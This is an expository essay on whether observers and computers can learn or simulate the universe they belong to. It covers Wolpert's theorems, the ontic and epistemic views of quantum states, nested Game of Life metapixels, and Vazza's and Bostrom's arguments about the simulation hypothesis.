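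When chance is involved, Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. If each of two devices has two possible set-ups, chosen independently and with equal probability, the product of their accuracies in inferring each other is at most 1/4. Both can reach 1/2, for instance by always getting one question right and guessing at the other. The bound looks like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits the product of two uncertainties, but Wolpert can't derive that principle because his framework contains no distances or times.

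These theorems hold in any universe, but we can learn little from them about what is hidden in ours. The quantities they prove an observer cannot infer are mostly answers given by the observers themselves. Wolpert proves that for any quantity with at least three possible values, some device could infer it, provided the set of possible histories is countable. Each observer has some quantity it cannot infer, but the theorems don't imply that the state of a photon is hidden from every observer.

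### What the amplitudes describe

How much an observer of 50 qubits misses depends on what a quantum state is. Spekkens calls a state "ontic" if it is part of reality and "epistemic" if it represents someone's knowledge. He reports that most physicists and philosophers of physics regard a quantum state as ontic when it is as specific as the theory allows. It is ontic in Everett's interpretation, in theories where the wave function really collapses, and in Bohmian mechanics, where it guides the particles. On this view, the 10^15 amplitudes are facts about the qubits, and an observer with one copy can read only 50 bits. Even a part of the world with unlimited memory could then learn only a tiny fraction of the world's state.

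If the state is epistemic, the amplitudes resemble the odds for 50 coins. When the coins may influence one another, listing the probability of every possible result also takes about 10^15 numbers, and one toss reveals 50 bits. The probabilities are not facts hidden in the coins, and it is no surprise that a single toss isn't enough to read or copy an unknown set of odds. On this view, an observer who fails to learn the amplitudes has not missed 10^15 facts, though there may be other facts about the qubits that the observer doesn't know.

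Spekkens admits that he has no good answer to the question of what those facts are. A theorem that Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published in 2012 makes the question harder to answer. In the toy theory, a system in state 1 is compatible with both "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". Suppose qubits likewise had underlying states, some of them compatible with both |0⟩ and an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. An experimenter prepares two qubits separately, each in one of these two ways, which gives four possible combinations. Quantum theory allows a joint measurement with four results, each of which never occurs for a different one of the combinations. But sometimes both qubits would be in underlying states compatible with either preparation, so the pair would be compatible with all four combinations. None of the four results could then occur, although the measurement has to give one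 of them.

Defenders of the epistemic view can deny that separately prepared qubits have independent underlying states, or that such states exist at all. In relational quantum mechanics, for example, a system has properties only relative to other systems that interact with it. There would then be no complete state of the world that an observer could fail to learn.

An observer's failure to learn something does not settle whether it exists. In the world that Fankhauser and colleagues describe, every particle always has an exact position and momentum, but the inhabitants can never learn both and might reasonably doubt that both exist. In our world, Bell tests cannot reveal hidden values, but they have ruled out the local kind that the toy theories assume, unless experimenters' choices of what to measure are correlated with those values.

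## Can a universe be simulated from inside itself?

In quantum theory, an observer cannot copy the world's unknown state into a computer. Simpler worlds, such as the Game of Life, do not have this obstacle. The Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. Under these rules, part of the grid can run its own Game of Life.

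### Life inside Life

According to *Unit Cell*, David Bell built the first pattern that behaves like a single cell of Conway's Game of Life in 1996. Brice Due finished a more versatile one, the OTCA metapixel, in 2006. It is a block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells, and every 35,328 steps the whole block turns on, turns off or stays as it is, according to the rules of the game. When the block is on, moving patterns fill its interior, so it looks like a lit cell from a distance.

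The reference page *OTCA metapixel* explains how the block counts its neighbours. In each cycle, a row of nine "spaceships", small patterns that travel across the grid, sets off around the block. The row loses one spaceship for every neighbouring block that is on. Two columns of nine slots each contain the rule, one for when the block is off and one for when it is on. The number of missing spaceships determines which slot applies, and the block will be on in the next cycle if that slot contains a certain small pattern. Filling different slots changes the rule the blocks follow.

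Metapixels can also be the cells of larger metapixels.

| | Cells along each side | Cells in total | Steps of the grid for one simulated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Metapixel | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 35,328 |
| Metapixel made of metapixels | 4.2 million | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.2 billion |
| One level more | 8.6 billion | 7.4 × 10^19 | 4.4 × 10^13 |

In 2016 Adam Goucher used the doubly nested blocks to make a "blinker", a row of three lit cells that switches between horizontal and vertical. It returns to its starting position after two simulated steps, or 2,496,135,168 steps of the underlying grid. An ordinary program can run these steps in a day because it stores each repeated pattern only once, along with what that pattern turned into.

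A finite grid cannot simulate the whole of itself in this way. A grid with 2,048,000 cells along each side has 4.2 trillion cells, but it has room for only 1,000 by 1,000 metapixels, which simulate a grid of a million cells. To include the metapixels in the simulation, each of their cells would need a metapixel of its own. A more compact design could simulate more cells, but not the whole grid, because the counting argument applies to any part of a finite grid.

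An endless grid has room for endless nesting. *Life Universe* (2023) describes an animation in which every cell is a metapixel made of smaller cells and is itself a cell of a larger metapixel. How a metapixel is drawn at a given moment depends on whether it and its eight neighbours are on, whether it was on before, and how far through the cycle it is, which makes about 36 million possibilities. But the neighbours' states depend on the larger metapixel that contains them, which depends on a larger one still, so an exact calculation would never end.

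The program generates a larger metapixel only when the viewer zooms out or waits long enough to need one, so it never stores the infinite world. It chooses each metapixel at random from those that fit what the viewer has already seen, so the viewer never finds an inconsistency. Each new level covers 35,328 times as much time as the last, so even 5,000 trillion steps require at most four new levels.

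### A computer that describes its own universe

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a computer can work out the state of the entire universe that contains it, including its own state. His proof of this "self-simulation lemma" relies on two assumptions:

1. The universe is computable. Given its complete state at the start, some program can calculate its state after any number of steps.
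2. The universe contains a computer that can run any program and can read in the state of its surroundings.

Wolpert notes that many physicists accept both, but he does not claim that our universe satisfies either. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) rejects the first and concludes that no computer could be simulating us. It argues that a complete theory of physics would contain truths that no algorithm can reach. But there are also questions about the Game of Life that no algorithm can answer, and the game is still easy to simulate step by step.

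The difficulty is that the program has to calculate what a computer running it will do, but adding the program's text to the program changes that text. The recursion theorem, which the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, solves this problem. Because the universe is computable, there is a procedure that takes any program and any surroundings and calculates the state of the universe at step 100 if the computer starts with that program. The theorem guarantees that at least one program gives the same result as the procedure gives for that program. This program can refer to its own text in the same way as the instruction that writes itself out in full. A computer that starts with it will eventually stop with a correct description of the whole universe at step 100, whatever the computer's surroundings were at the start.

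One of Wolpert's examples makes this less mysterious. In a version with the ring of six switches, a computer beside the ring has to describe the whole world at second 100:

1. At the start, the computer copies the six settings into its memory.
2. It does nothing but count until it reaches 100. Its memory then contains the six starting settings and the number 100.
3. It works out how the ring was set at second 100. By then the pattern has gone round 16 times and moved four places further.
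4. It writes these six settings after the starting settings and the number 100.

The memory now contains a complete description of the world at second 100. The starting settings and the number are what the memory contained at that second, and the new settings describe the ring. The computer can also record what its processor was doing.

Wolpert considers this mild cheating, because the computer makes itself easy to describe by doing almost nothing until the crucial moment. But a computer can also repeat the procedure without waiting. It describes one moment, then a later moment when it was writing the first description, and so on, adding each result to its record.

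### Memory that can always grow

The counting argument does not rule out Wolpert's computer, because its memory can grow without limit while its surroundings have only finitely many states. Even in the ring example, the computer is larger than everything else. Not counting the processor, it needs 19 bits to hold the final description (6 for the starting settings, 7 for the number 100 and 6 for the later settings), while the ring has only six switches. The last six bits of memory were still blank at second 100, which is guaranteed only if the computer started in a known state.

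A fixed memory is therefore enough to describe one moment in one small world. But a 7-bit counter cannot count past 127, and a record that keeps growing will fill any fixed memory. The lemma covers every moment and every computable universe only because its computer has unlimited memory. *Diagonalizing Through the $\omega$-Chain* (2026) considers machines with a fixed time limit and shows that none of them can simulate itself within that limit, because simulating a step always takes more work than performing it.

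Wolpert illustrates the lemma with a laptop whose owner can always add more memory. In a real universe, the new memory would be made of matter from the laptop's surroundings, and the Bekenstein bound limits how much information that matter could hold. In a finite universe, the owner would eventually run out of matter to add. In an infinite universe, the supply might never run out, but the laptop could never finish recording the exact state of its surroundings. So although the lemma shows that a universe can describe itself without contradiction, it gives little reason to think that ours could.

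Reading in the data is a problem even when simulating a small region. Wolpert asks whether the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state, would prevent self-simulation in a quantum universe, and leaves the question open. Any difficulty would come from the computer's surroundings, since the computer itself could start in a known state.

### Why the copy runs late

The computer beside the ring finishes its description of second 100 after second 100, and Wolpert proved that some delay is unavoidable. Suppose the computer had finished by second 100 and kept its answer in memory. Its memory at that second would contain descriptions of both the surroundings and the memory itself. Together these would be longer than the memory, which is impossible.

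Like Tristram Shandy, the computer also falls further behind the longer it works. If simulating one minute takes two minutes, the simulation is 30 minutes behind after one hour and five hours behind after ten. At the one-hour mark, it shows the computer at minute 30, when the computer's own simulation had reached minute 15. That simulation in turn shows the computer at minute 15, when its simulation had reached minute 7.5. Twelve levels down, the simulation has not yet completed its first second, so the regress ends. Wolpert has not determined how short the delay could be.

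This fits with Wolpert's earlier theorem, published in 2001, that no computer inside a universe can predict everything correctly. He interprets the theorem to mean that nobody can build a computer that is certain to process information faster than the universe does. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* makes the stronger claim that no universe can contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe itself.

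In the proof, two computers again have to answer questions about each other's answers, this time by a deadline, and the questions are chosen so that the computers cannot both be right. The result holds even in a finite world without chaos. It also holds if someone gives a computer the right answer beforehand, because the computer might still give a different one.

The self-simulating computer avoids this problem by describing a moment before its answer existed. Nothing that happened at second 100 could depend on a description completed later. If the computer had to describe the moment at which it output its answer, another machine could read that answer and do the opposite of what it described.

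### What a simulation would cost

Wolpert's lemma leaves out energy. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) examined the "simulation hypothesis", the idea that our world is a program running on somebody else's computer. He calculated what such a program would require if the computer's universe had the same physics as ours.

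He used the Bekenstein bound to estimate the number of bits. To estimate the energy, he used the thermodynamic result that erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. He assumed that the computer was as cold as the radiation left over from the big bang, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which gives about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

| What the computer simulates | Finest detail | Bits | Energy to write them once |
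|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 metres | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 joules |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 metres | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 joules |
| The Earth in less detail | 1.2 × 10^-23 metres | 1.7 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 joules |

Simulating the visible universe would take about 3 × 10^30 times all the energy it contains. Simulating the Earth in full detail would require converting about 140,000 suns entirely into energy, and Vazza expects every step of the simulation to need a similar amount of energy.

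For the less detailed Earth, Vazza asked how coarse a simulation could be without conflicting with experiments. He based the limit on neutrinos, which interact so weakly that they can cross the whole planet. The most energetic neutrinos physicists have detected had about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres. He argues that a simulation has to resolve this length everywhere inside the Earth. Cosmic rays reach higher energies, but they stop in the atmosphere or near the ground, so a simulation would not have to resolve their shorter wavelengths in the interior.

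This version needs only as much energy as the sun gives off in about two minutes, but it would run extremely slowly. Light crosses 1.2 × 10^-23 metres in about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so one second of simulated time takes more than 10^31 steps. Vazza considered the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole, here roughly a nanometre across. By his figures, it would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. Even with steps of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured, each simulated second would take minutes or hours.

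Vazza's figure for the Earth in full detail is much too high as an estimate of what it takes to record the Earth's actual state, because ordinary matter has far less entropy than the Bekenstein bound allows. If every kilogram of the Earth had as much entropy as a kilogram of water, the total would be about 2 × 10^51 bits. The full-detail figure is more than 10^23 times larger than that. His figure for the less detailed Earth happens to be about right.

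The energy requirements are also open to doubt, because they come from erasing information, and a computer that never erases any can in principle avoid them. Vazza acknowledges this but argues that a computer has to erase bits to correct its errors. The speed estimate does not depend on the energy needed for erasure, but it assumes that the computer updates every part of the Earth at every step.

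### Filling in detail when someone looks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already rejected that last assumption in the 2003 paper that started the modern debate. He argued that at least one of three things is true: civilisations almost always die out before they can simulate people like us, those that survive run hardly any such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. He conceded that nobody could simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. But he thought a simulation could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, keep only rough versions of distant stars, and add microscopic detail when somebody used a microscope.

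Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, compares this with computer games, which draw only what a player can see and may create new landscape as the player approaches it. He replies to Vazza that criticisms that assume a fully detailed simulation miss the point. The program behind *Life Universe* works this way when it creates larger metapixels on demand.

Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar reply in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which had also published Vazza's article. They accept that his calculations are probably correct but deny that the calculations apply to Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only that people have convincing and consistent experiences. A game can stop a car from driving through a wall without simulating the wall's molecules.

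On this view, a simulation could account for the neutrinos without a detailed model of the Earth's interior. It would only need to produce flashes in the detectors at the right rate and from the right directions. This could reduce the computation enormously. If a human eye sends the brain ten million bits a second, the eyes of eight billion people send about 1.6 × 10^17 bits a second. Vazza's less detailed Earth has about 10^34 times as many bits, and the computer has to update all of them every 4 × 10^-32 seconds.

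Edge and Brown also cite an estimate that people use only about ten bits a second to make decisions. That figure is too low for this purpose, because a simulation has to supply whatever people might notice, even if they ignore most of it. Neither figure includes the work of determining what people should see.

Vazza objects that different people's experiences have to agree, and that once people do physics experiments, keeping the simulation consistent soon becomes as demanding as simulating the planet. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) answered on the social network Mastodon that he stood by his view.

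How much work a simulation can skip depends on what its inhabitants can check. Nobody can calculate next month's weather from today's, so any plausible weather will do, as long as the computer keeps a record of what people saw. But suppose people inside the simulation run a computer for a year to find the factors of a very large number. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, so the outer computer has to find them too. Unless it has a better method, it will need about as many operations as the simulated computer. Bostrom recognised this kind of exception in 2003, when he mentioned systems designed to use unobserved microscopic events to produce results that people can verify.

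He adds that simulators could correct mistakes by editing people's memories or by rerunning the simulation from a saved state. That would make a simulation that uses little computing power easier to maintain, but the hypothesis much harder to test, since people would not remember the mistakes.

### This universe or a simpler one

A simulation that fills in detail on demand is not a complete copy of our universe. If nobody has seen a particular pebble on a distant planet, the simulation need not include it. Even if Bostrom is right that such simulations are possible, they are no exception to the counting argument, because they do not represent every possible difference in a world like ours.

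The counting argument and Wolpert's proof of delay apply to a computer that reproduces the universe it is in. They don't rule out simulating a smaller universe or a simplified version of this one. Astronomers routinely simulate how galaxies form. Vazza mentions one such simulation, Illustris-1, which produced about 1.6 × 10^13 bits (two terabytes) of raw data. He has also estimated that a few times 10^16 bits are enough to describe the large-scale evolution of the network of galaxies and gas across the visible universe. These simulations leave out nearly everything that happens inside a galaxy, but many questions don't require that detail.

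Vazza's estimates apply whether or not the computer is part of the universe it simulates, but they assume that the computer obeys physics like ours. To see how much the results depend on this assumption, he generated a million imaginary universes, randomly varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, a computer could simulate the less detailed Earth in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, adjusted for the conditions there. The constants in those universes differ from ours by many orders of magnitude, and Vazza does not know whether any of them could support life. He adds that nobody can say what would be possible in a universe with entirely different laws.

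### Simulations inside simulations

If simulated people build computers and run simulations of their own, the outermost computer has to perform all the computation. Bostrom suggests that its owners could limit the computing power that simulated civilisations use, or end a simulation when it needed too much. Most civilisations would then be simulated and never run simulations of people like themselves.

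In a universe that simulates itself, every level of simulation has the same laws and can run the same programs, and the levels differ only in speed. Its inhabitants could not tell by experiment which level they were on. Wolpert argues that his lemma therefore refutes a premise used by some critics of the simulation hypothesis, that each level must be less powerful than the one above it. Those critics conclude that after finitely many levels there is one whose inhabitants cannot simulate anybody. Wolpert also proved that no general procedure can determine, for every possible universe, whether it can simulate itself.

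His reply depends on memory that can always grow. If memory is fixed, the critics are right that the levels run out. A grid with 2,048,000 cells along each side can use metapixels to simulate a grid with 1,000 cells along each side, but that smaller grid is too small to hold even one metapixel.
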